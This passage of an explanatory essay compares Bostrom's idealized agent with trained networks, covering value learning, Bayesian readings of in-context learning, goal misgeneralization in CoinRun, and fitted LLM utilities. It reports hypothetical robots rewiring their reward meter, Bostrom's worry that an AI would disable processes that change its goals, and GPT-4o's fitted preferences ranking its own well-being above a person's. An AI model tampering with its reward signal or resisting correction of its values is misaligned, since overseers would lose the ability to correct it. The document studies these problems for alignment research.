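The three robots choose different plans. The reward maximizer rewires the meter. The observation-utility maximizer leaves the meter alone and mows, despite a 40% chance that mowing destroys the meadow she wanted. The value learner asks, and it values rewiring at 4 only because the long grass would survive, giving no weight to the meter reading.

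The value learner has no rule that tells it to ask; it asks because it is uncertain. If it assigned a probability of 0.95 to her wanting the lawn short, mowing at once would have an expected value of 9.5, and it would mow without disturbing her to ask. If it were that confident and wrong, it would be as careless as the second robot.

### What the value learner learns from

Bostrom explains value learning with a sealed envelope that contains a description of some values. The AI's final goal is to realize those values, but it hasn't read the description. From what it knows about people, it can guess that the values are more likely to involve reducing suffering than covering every lake with plastic bags. It has a strong reason to find out more, and until it does, to avoid irreversible actions such as turning the planet into computers, in case the values concern human welfare. As it learns, its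 beliefs about the values change, but its final goal stays the same (pp. 192–193).

This moves the difficulty from the values to the criterion, which has to connect the agent's observations to hypotheses about what is valuable. Even referring to the envelope is hard, because if the goal is to realize whatever the letter says, the AI could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. The goal has to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time, so the programmers also have to define time. If they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI could turn back the hands (pp. 193–196).

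Similar problems arise when an agent learns its values from evidence that it can influence. Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold if that future came about. This is reasonable when the evidence is reliable. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich, which should want to fly to the customer's home or workplace, depending on where it learns the customer is. But suppose the garden robot has to use the meter to learn what the owner wants, and it takes the number shown as the true value of the garden. If it rewires the meter, it will see a score of 10 for long grass. Only an owner who wanted wildflowers would give that score, so the robot would conclude that she wanted wildflowers and that the garden was perfect. It foresees this, so it gives the plan a value of 10 and rewires the meter.

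Everitt and Hutter proved that a value learner of this kind gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer would. In their remedy, the agent predicts both what the meter will show after an action and what score the garden would deserve, given its current beliefs about what the owner wants. It may only take actions for which the two predictions agree. If the robot mows, both predictions give a score of 10 a probability of 0.6. If it rewires the meter, the meter is certain to show 10, but the probability that long grass deserves 10 is only 0.4. The rule therefore forbids rewiring, and nobody has to tell the robot what counts as tampering.

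Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent under this rule no longer gains anything by changing the evidence. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designer must also supply a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions of reward whenever nobody has tampered with the signal. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this reliably. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied the more general problem of agents with a motive to manipulate how they learn their values, and described an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

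Bostrom thought value learning might be the best solution, but he called it a research program rather than an available technique (p. 201). He also wanted the right motivation to be in place before the AI could fully represent human concepts. The AI's representation of its goal would then have to keep referring to the same value while the AI revised its whole picture of the world, perhaps several times. He left open how to achieve this (pp. 196–197).

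### Values that grow out of experience

People acquire complex values without anyone specifying them. Bostrom calls this associative value accretion and gives a simplified account of it (pp. 189–190). In his account, we are born with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with tendencies to acquire further preferences from experience. For example, we may come to value what the people around us value.

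People can end up with final goals that contain more information than the genome could hold. For example, someone who loves another person cares about that person's well-being for its own sake, but our genes contain no definition of a person or of well-being. Instead, they build a brain that forms these concepts as it grows up in a normal human environment, and some mechanism that attaches value to them rather than to flowerpots or corkscrews. A much simpler version of this mechanism makes a chick become attached to a suitable moving object that it sees on its first day. The chick's genes don't determine which object.

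The process differs from value learning because experience changes the goals themselves, not just beliefs about a fixed goal. It also doesn't require programmers to define happiness in code, since the agent forms concepts first and then develops values based on them. Of the methods in the chapter, this one most resembles how values develop through training.

Bostrom nevertheless thought that closely copying the human process was unpromising. Evolution took a very long time to produce the mechanism, whose details are hard to recover. The mechanism probably also depends on the structure of the human brain, so it might not work in a machine with a different structure. If engineers could copy whole brains accurately, they could copy an adult who already had human values and wouldn't need to repeat the process (p. 190). Even a machine with the right mechanism might need an upbringing much like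 a child's, and a small difference in its innate tendencies could make it react very differently to the same event (n. 10, p. 291). If the copied mechanism were slightly wrong, the AI might generalize from its experience in ways that people don't and acquire goals that nobody intended (p. 207).

Bostrom was more open to an artificial substitute. It wouldn't have to reproduce human nature, and he thought it might be better if it didn't, because humans have a tendency to evil that would be intolerable in a very powerful machine. But the machine would have to differ from us in particular ways, such as being more reliably compassionate, and he didn't know whether anyone could make it do so (p. 190).

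Bostrom's last concern is that once an AI had some final goals, it might see any process that could change them as a threat and switch off the mechanism. This would be useful if it happened after the AI had acquired the right values and before it acquired any wrong ones, but the designers would have to get the timing right (p. 190). People don't usually try to stop their own values from developing. In an endnote, Bostrom suggests several possible reasons, including that we have no convenient way to do it and that we may value being able to change. He also says that a "coldly calculating utility-maximizing algorithm" is a poor description of human motivation (n. 11, p. 291). His concern therefore depends on the AI fitting that description better than we do, even though it would have acquired its values in much the same way.

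## Do language models learn as the ideal agent does?

The ideal agent learns only by applying Bayes' theorem to each observation, whereas a language model learns in two ways. During training, gradient descent changes the model's weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to the text it is given, for instance by continuing a pattern after a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The comparison with the ideal agent is much stronger for in-context learning than for training, and it begins with a link between predicting text and compressing it.

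### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible, and the sender and receiver have the same language model. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, so tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1, 2 and 3 bits.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these code lengths. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. The sender then divides the actual first token's share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. After the three tokens above, the remaining range is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and about six binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. The receiver runs the same model, divides the range in the same way, and reads off the tokens.

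This number of bits is the loss that pretraining reduces, apart from the base of the logarithm. When the quiz model's probability for "Canberra" rose from 0.3 to 0.6, encoding that token took one bit fewer. A model that predicts text better therefore compresses it into fewer bits.

Solomonoff's predictor is the theoretical limit of this process. With it, a sequence generated by an ℓ-bit program takes at most ℓ bits to encode, however long the sequence is. No computable predictor can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining on internet text as an approximation of this universal compression with limited resources. They expect the approximation to improve with scale, but say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

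In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how general this compression is, using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the recordings to 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns in each image or recording from the part it had already processed.

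These percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and a receiver needs the model to decompress the file. Those gigabytes would count in Solomonoff's theory, which uses the length of the whole program that produces the data.

A sender can transmit the text that a model trains on without sending the weights. The receiver starts with the same untrained network and the same training code, which is short. Both sides use the current weights to predict the next batch of text, the sender transmits the bits needed to encode that batch given the predictions, and both sides then perform the same training step on it. The total message length is the length of the code plus the sum of the network's losses on each token when it first predicted that token. A network that learns quickly from its data therefore compresses the data well in this scheme,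 even if it has trillions of weights.

### What gradient descent leaves out

Good compression doesn't show that a network learned as the ideal agent would. A Bayesian unsure about the right weights would give every possible setting a probability, update these probabilities on the data, and average the predictions of all the settings. Gradient descent ordinarily keeps one setting and adjusts it a little at a time.

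Gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating even in a network with a single weight, w, which stands for the probability that a coin lands heads. Let the loss be (w − 1)² after heads and w² after tails, and let the step size be 0.25. Each flip then moves w halfway towards 1 or 0. Starting from 0.5, heads followed by tails takes w to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Tails followed by heads takes it to 0.25 and then to 0.625. A Bayesian who thought the order of the flips was irrelevant would reach the same conclusion in both cases. Smaller steps reduce the effect of order, but gradient descent still doesn't multiply a prior by the probability of the evidence.

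Solomonoff's predictor also starts with every program among its hypotheses, so it eventually learns any computable pattern in its data. A neural network can fail to learn a simple pattern however long it trains. Which patterns it learns depends on its architecture, its data and the amount of computation.

### Why prediction can make a network Bayesian

A network with one setting of its weights can still make the same predictions as a Bayesian agent. Suppose a trainer generates many sequences of colored lights from the three worlds used earlier, in proportion to their prior probabilities: 4/7 from world A (always green), 2/7 from world B (alternating) and 1/7 from world C (green twice, then always red). The network has to predict each light from the ones before it.

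Among the sequences that begin with two greens, four out of five continue with a third. If the network gives green a probability of p at that point, its average loss is −0.8 log₂ p − 0.2 log₂(1 − p) bits. The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is about 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 1.34 bits at p = 0.99. The ideal agent's posterior for world A after two greens was also 4/5. A network that minimized its loss would therefore give the Bayesian answer, although nobody programmed Bayes' theorem into it.

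Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give the general proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. It applies to any type of network, including transformers, which underlie nearly all current language models. But it describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may lack the data, capacity or training to become one. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that the posterior is over the hidden facts behind each sequence, such as which world the lights come from, and not over the network's weights. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that successful predictions of this kind don't make gradient training a form of Bayesian updating.

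The prior of such a network is the mix of sequences in its training data, so a language model gives higher probability to what people write more often. Bostrom's agent instead starts with a prior that favors simple worlds. If a third of the posts on some forum call Sydney the capital of Australia, the best prediction for a similar post gives Sydney a probability of 1/3. That is a good posterior for the next word, but it would be a poor one for whether Sydney is the capital.

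A trainer could choose data to bring a network closer to Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs running on universal Turing machines. If the programs had unlimited running time and were generated in a suitable way, Solomonoff's predictor would be the best predictor of their output. In practice, the programs had to be short and stop after a limited time. Larger networks generally predicted the data better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. Nobody could measure how far the networks' predictions were from Solomonoff's, because no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions.

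Ordinary text comes from a mixture too. A prompt consisting of "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Australia:" could be a list of capitals or of largest cities. If lists of capitals are nine times as common in the training data and both kinds fit the examples equally well, a Bayesian predictor gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. If the prompt also included "Turkey: Istanbul", the predictor would give nearly all the probability to "Sydney". It identifies the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change in its weights.

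Xie and colleagues proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They modeled text as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models, sources that move at random between states a reader can't see and produce a token in each one. Each document came from one source, just as a real document keeps to one subject. They proved that an ideal predictor of these documents would identify the right source from a prompt with enough examples, even though the prompt joins the examples in a way the documents don't. The proof assumes, among other things, that the examples make it possible to tell the sources apart.

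They also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on artificial text of this kind, and both learned in context. The order of the examples affected the results, as it often does in large language models. Neither the proof nor the experiment shows that a model uses Bayesian inference to respond to an ordinary prompt, a limit that *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* also stresses.

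### Small networks with exact answers to match

Nobody knows the correct posterior for the next word of a novel. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used artificial tasks for which they could calculate it, and called them "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one task, a secret code gives each of 20 symbols its own replacement, and no two symbols share one. The network sees pairs from the code and predicts how the next symbol translates. After 16 pairs, four outputs are left, so the correct posterior gives each a probability of 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many for a network to memorize.

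Another task uses hidden Markov models with five states and new rules for every sequence. The network has to keep revising its probabilities as the hidden state changes. A third task tests whether the network can look up a symbol's partner in a list of pairs it has just seen.

Agarwal and colleagues compared four types of network. A transformer can look up any earlier position in the text directly. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and stores information in a fixed-size memory. Mamba, a newer design, also has a fixed-size memory, but what it keeps depends more flexibly on the input. The fourth was a plain network that received the whole sequence at once and had no special means of relating its parts. The first two columns of results give the average error in the network's uncertainty, in bits (four equally likely answers amount to 2 bits of uncertainty).

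| Network | Secret code | Hidden states | Lookup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

A transformer tuned for the hidden-state task had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. On sequences of 50 steps the error rose to about 0.029 bits, which is still small. A network that had only memorized how to handle 20 steps should have done much worse. All four types of network had the same Bayesian optimum, but only some got near it, so we can't tell from the proof about the optimum alone what a given network will learn.

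Other artificial tasks provide similar evidence. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the predictions of a transformer trained on 12.8 million prompts differed from the exact Bayesian predictions at first, but the gap almost disappeared after three or four examples.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the task harder by leaving the type of rule uncertain. The network is given inputs and outputs of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 15. Half of the functions shift every number by the same amount, going back to 0 after 15, and the rest scramble the numbers at random. Suppose the first two pairs fit a shift. The first pair fixes the size of the shift, so the second output was certain if the function is a shift but had only a 1/15 chance of fitting if it is a scramble. The probability of a shift therefore rises from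 1/2 to 15/16, or about 0.94. A third matching pair raises it to about 0.995. Under Bayes' theorem, the more restrictive rule becomes more probable without any explicit reward for simplicity.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the exact uncertainty on this task, and one with 152 million weights came within 0.005. When Dalal and colleagues gave the numbers new arbitrary names in every sequence and supplied a key, the small network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17. When the arbitrary names stayed the same throughout training, a small network's error was 0.009 bits. Changing the names in every sequence makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian who has the key, but it made this task almost impossible for the networks to learn.

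Small networks could still learn other rules after the numbers were renamed, including functions that swap numbers in pairs, so that if 3 becomes 9, then 9 becomes 3. A transformer can recognize such a rule by finding the current input among the earlier outputs, without any arithmetic. But the networks failed to learn rules of the form y = ax + b, with the numbers wrapping around at 17, even when the numbers kept their usual names. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.12 with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual training schedule that had helped with shifts, so a better training method might succeed. Solomonoff's predictor would need very little more data to find this rule than to find a shift, because the rule is only slightly longer.

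### Testing large language models

A large language model is harder to test because it has no known prior. If its predictions differ from a particular Bayesian calculation, it may simply have a different prior. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) therefore used the martingale property, which doesn't depend on the prior. A Bayesian's predictions should stay the same on average when it generates more data from them and updates on that data.

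For example, suppose a Bayesian first considers every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees three heads in four flips. It gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is again 2/3. If a language model also started at 2/3 but moved to 0.8 after generating a head and 0.6 after generating a tail, its average would be about 0.73, so its probability of heads would have risen on average without any new data from the coin.

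Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 flips of a simulated coin and had them repeatedly generate 25 or 100 more. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. When the models generated 25 flips, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4's often didn't. When they generated 100, many models' results fell outside that range. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 had problems in other versions of the test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data consisted of sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

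Falck and colleagues relied mainly on the shorter runs because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each flip would do so at some point in about 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. GPT-3 did better than its two successors, and Falck and colleagues suggest this may be because the later models were trained to follow instructions. That would make sense, because only pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next token the right probability.

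The test also assumes that a Bayesian would consider the order of the data irrelevant, as it is for flips of an ordinary coin. The martingale property need not hold for a Bayesian who suspects that the coin is wearing down and so expects later flips to differ from earlier ones.

In one sense, a language model with fixed weights is always Bayesian. Multiplying its token probabilities gives a probability for every possible text. If we treat each complete text as a possible world, reading the first ten tokens rules out every text that begins differently, and the model's prediction for the eleventh is exactly what conditionalizing on the remaining texts would give. This is true even of a network with random weights, so being Bayesian in this sense doesn't show how well a model learns. Falck and colleagues found that the models' implied priors over texts don't treat coin flips as a sensible statistician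 would. In this sense, a failed test is evidence of a bad prior rather than a departure from Bayes' theorem.

The same point affects another result from Dalal and colleagues, who gave ready-made language models the task with numbers that may swap in pairs and compared their answers with the exact posterior. GPT-4o's implied probability that the function swapped pairs was off by 0.18 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50, compared with 0.004 for the researchers' small transformer. But the exact posterior assumes that half of all the functions swap pairs. The small transformer had trained on such functions, while the language models were told only that no two inputs shared an output. A reasonable person given the same prompt might have started with a much lower probability of swaps. The measurements were also rough, since the researchers could see only the top five token probabilities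 for some models and had to estimate the rest from 20 samples.

More recent tests find that language models update more accurately when they can reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models of several families and release years failed to update accurately when they had to answer at once, even where the exact posterior was simple. All the models improved substantially on a task called 20Q when they could use their built-in reasoning modes, in which they write out intermediate steps first. Modern reasoning models sometimes came close to the exact posterior. Dalal and colleagues had found no such benefit from asking three older models to think step by step. With that prompt, the models gave the right number 6% to 9% of the time, hardly better than the 6.25% expected from guessing.

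### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

If a language model's implied prior suits a task badly, more training can change it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred. From these choices it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. Each feature has five possible weights, so there are at most 625 kinds of user, and a simple program can calculate the exact posterior.

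Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on this program's recommendations and another on the flights that users preferred. The first copy agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69% of the time. The original model agreed little more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

Copying the program's guesses worked better than learning from the right answers because, in the first round, the right answers are partly noise to the model. They depend on preferences that nobody could yet infer, while the program's recommendation depends only on what the model has also seen. With unlimited data, the noise would average out and both copies of the model should approach the same Bayesian prediction. The comparison also somewhat favors the copy trained on the program's guesses, because it measures agreement with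 that program.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple readouts to estimate the program's posterior from the activity of each layer. These worked in the middle layers of both copies, though better in the first. To test whether the models used this information, they altered the activity to resemble that for a user with a different preference, such as one who cared strongly about price. The first copy's recommendation then changed or stayed the same, as the new posterior required, with 77% accuracy. The second copy's accuracy was 52%, close to chance. The alteration had to cover many tokens and several layers, which suggests that the model doesn't store its posterior in one place.

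Tsvilodub and colleagues also passed the estimated beliefs to the program's formula for choosing a flight. For the first copy, this raised agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from its beliefs rather than how it uses them. For the second copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it evidently had information it wasn't using. They conclude that the first copy is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but isn't a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They tested it on only one kind of task, so we don't know whether the same training would help a model update its beliefs about anything other than a user's preferences.

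"Approximately Bayesian" therefore has a precise meaning only where someone has fixed the prior. For small transformers trained on a suitable family of artificial tasks, it means their predictions differ from exact Bayesian predictions by a few hundredths of a bit or less. For general-purpose language models, the evidence supports only the looser claim that their probabilities usually move in the right direction as examples accumulate. The size of the error depends on the task, the training and the time allowed for reasoning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tries to extend the Bayesian account to large models, but acknowledges that the earlier arguments for it came from toy settings. None of these tests supports the view that gradient descent itself maintains a posterior over possible worlds.

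### Learning to solve problems faster

All of these tests compare a model's predictions with those of an ideal agent that needs no time to think, so they leave out the time that learning saves, which is a large part of what a real system gains from it. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) study tasks where a computer can check any proposed solution, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. A machine with unlimited time could solve these without learning, by trying every possible answer until one passed. Achille and Soatto argue that the value of learning here is in finding the answer sooner.

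In one of their examples, a language model has to find the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The ideal agent is certain of the answer from the start, as it is of any digit of pi, but a real solver benefits from knowing a theorem that implies any whole-number zero must divide 120. That leaves 32 candidates, counting negative numbers. The model soon finds that 2 works, factors the polynomial, and gets the other two zeros, 5 and −12.

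They start from an older result by Leonid Levin and Solomonoff. There is a universal solver that takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialized solver for a task, where ℓ is the length of the specialized solver's program in bits. Suppose that program is 20 bits long and takes one second. The universal solver may then need 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If experience with similar problems makes it possible to describe the same program in 10 bits, the limit falls to 2¹⁰ seconds, or about 17 minutes.

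Achille and Soatto extend this result to systems that work step by step and partly at random, as language models do when they reason in writing. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits the training data and the solution share. Ten bits of shared information can therefore make a solver about a thousand times as fast.

Simplicity plays a different role here than in Solomonoff's theory. The maximum speed-up also depends on the complexity of whatever produced the data. If a 10-bit program generated all the training data and tasks, no amount of training could speed up a universal solver by more than a factor of about a thousand. A simple source is easy to predict, but a solver can learn less from it that would save time later. Achille and Soatto note that data drawn from Solomonoff's prior would offer no speed-up. Yet the networks of Grau-Moya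 and colleagues did benefit from training on roughly this kind of data. The two results are compatible because a universal solver can already run every program, while an untrained network still has to learn how to carry out computations.

Achille and Soatto also warn that a very large model with enough computing power could score well by searching through huge numbers of answers, without learning any method that carries over to other problems, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. Their theorems give the largest speed-up that data could provide, but don't show that gradient descent achieves it. The theorems also cover only tasks with a reliable check, so they don't apply directly to questions such as which flight a person would like.

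Bayesian updating takes computation, however. A language model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of calculation before it produces a token, and an exact posterior may require more. Writing out intermediate steps lets it calculate more, which may explain why reasoning improved the models' updating in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. So two models with the same evidence and equally good priors could reach different posteriors because one had learned a faster way to calculate.

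## Do trained systems have anything like a utility function?

Besides learning, the ideal agent chooses actions, and it needs a utility function to do so. Before asking whether a trained system has one, we have to separate four things people can mean when they say a machine has a goal.

Some programs store a function and use it to choose their actions. An old-fashioned chess program, for example, might contain a formula that counts 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn, and choose moves that lead to a high total. A programmer can find the formula and change the program's moves by editing a number in it. The explicit utility function of Bostrom's agent is a goal of this kind.

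A training objective is the loss or reward that developers use to adjust a network's weights, such as the rule that graded the quiz model's answers. After training, the model runs without this objective.

A network may also have an internal goal, in the form of a pattern of activity that represents an outcome and steers the network's output towards it. Developers don't write such a goal into the network explicitly, so researchers have to look for it in the weights and activity.

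Lastly, a utility function may be only a summary of choices. An economist can fit one to a shopper's purchases without claiming that the shopper's brain contains it. Fitting one is easy, because a function that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else fits any behavior perfectly, even that of a falling stone. A fitted function is informative only if it is much shorter than the list of choices it summarizes, or if it predicts new ones.

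### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural network agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

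During training, getting the coin always coincided with reaching the right-hand end, so agents earned the same reward whichever goal they pursued. Moving right was apparently easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

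This failure is easy to miss in the raw score because the coin is often on the agent's path. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To judge whether such an agent has a goal and not just a set of habits, Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses, much as the ideal agent would. Either the system pursues some reward function, or it is a "device", a policy that nobody optimized for anything. They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward and its behavior is more probable under the first hypothesis than the second. A program that always pressed the right-arrow key would be a device, and it would soon run into an enemy.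 An agent that gets past new obstacles in levels it has never seen is easier to explain as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues did the full calculation only for a simple grid world.

It is harder to say what the CoinRun network represented. Further experiments suggested that its actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chose moves, seemed to have learned to move right rather than to aim for the wall, while the critic seemed to have learned to value a location.

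| Sense of "goal" | Bostrom's ideal agent | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function stored in the program | its utility function | none |
| Training objective | none | 10 for the coin, 0 for anything else |
| Goal represented in a network | it has no network | unclear, since actor and critic differ |
| Summary of choices | the same utility function | getting to the right-hand end |

### Values in ordinary language

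Developers of language models use prose to describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the company's models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a business that builds on the model, and a user conflict. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, a list of principles that drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document that also explains the reasons for the values it describes.

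A computer can't execute either document, and they affect a model mainly through training. Suppose one principle is to be honest without hurting people needlessly, and a user shares a bad poem. Another model judges which of several replies fits the principles best, and reinforcement learning makes such replies more likely. Developers can also train a model on the document itself or on conversations that illustrate it. Deleting the sentence about honesty after training wouldn't change the model's behavior unless the document was also part of its input, whereas changing the utility function of Bostrom's agent could change its next action.

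Training on written values avoids having to define a value such as happiness in code, a difficulty central to the book. The author of a constitution can write "honest" without defining it, because the network has already learned from its training text how people use the word. This is closer to what Bostrom calls associative value accretion, in which values are acquired through experience, than to explicit coding. But an honest reply and a reply that sounds honest to the judge may earn the same reward every time, as with reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. We can't tell from the constitution which kind of reply a model has learned to produce.

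### Utilities from forced choices

To find out what language models value, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made 23 of them choose between outcomes. The outcomes came from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." For each pair, the models had to answer "A" or "B" for the outcome they preferred. They saw each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which the paper counts as indifference.

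They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the formula predicts that the language model will choose the horse about 84% of the time.

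The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fitted model describes preferences across all of them with 1,000 numbers. It also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and was more accurate for larger language models. Larger language models were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model answering at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is what an expected utility maximizer would assign.

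These utilities summarize a model's choices, but Mazeika and colleagues also looked for them inside the networks. They trained simple readouts to predict the utilities from a network's activity, and these worked better in larger models. This is some evidence of an internal goal, but a readout alone can't show that a network uses the information. The evidence would be stronger if changing the represented utility also changed the choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues used this kind of test on the beliefs of their flight-recommending models.

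The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings, but far below the 100% expected of an agent that always takes its best option.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own well-being more than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues derived such exchange rates by fitting a curve for the utility of N units of each good, U(N) = a ln N + b. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. A gap of 1.6 would make the rate 5 to 1, and a gap of 3 would make it 20 to 1, so a fairly small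 error in the utilities can cause a large error in the exchange rate.

Training can change these preferences too. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the assembly's votes. Llama's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities, but they again measured its choices between pairs of outcomes, which can't show whether the training changed an internal goal or only how the model answers such questions.

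### Where the summary breaks down

A utility function can fit one set of choices and fail on slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* They took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and made seven versions of each, with gradually better outcomes. For example, if one version says that a government lets a religious minority worship at home, a better one might let the minority worship in public, and a still better one might also protect its temples. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a better version over the same alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

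On average across 16 combinations of model and settings, the rate of choosing the ladder statement rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of cases. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the rate never fell, for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

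| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Models usually did better when they reasoned before answering. Larger models weren't consistently better, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, Mini. Reversals were most common for statements about personal freedom and religion, and least common for those about life and species.

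The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. One answer out of 20 can cause a dip, and an 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would lower the pass rate to about 60%. The overall trend was usually upwards. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that never chooses the ladder statement has a flat curve and passes. The curves of Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, were notably flat. The results are therefore evidence against a precise utility function, but they are compatible with a rough one.

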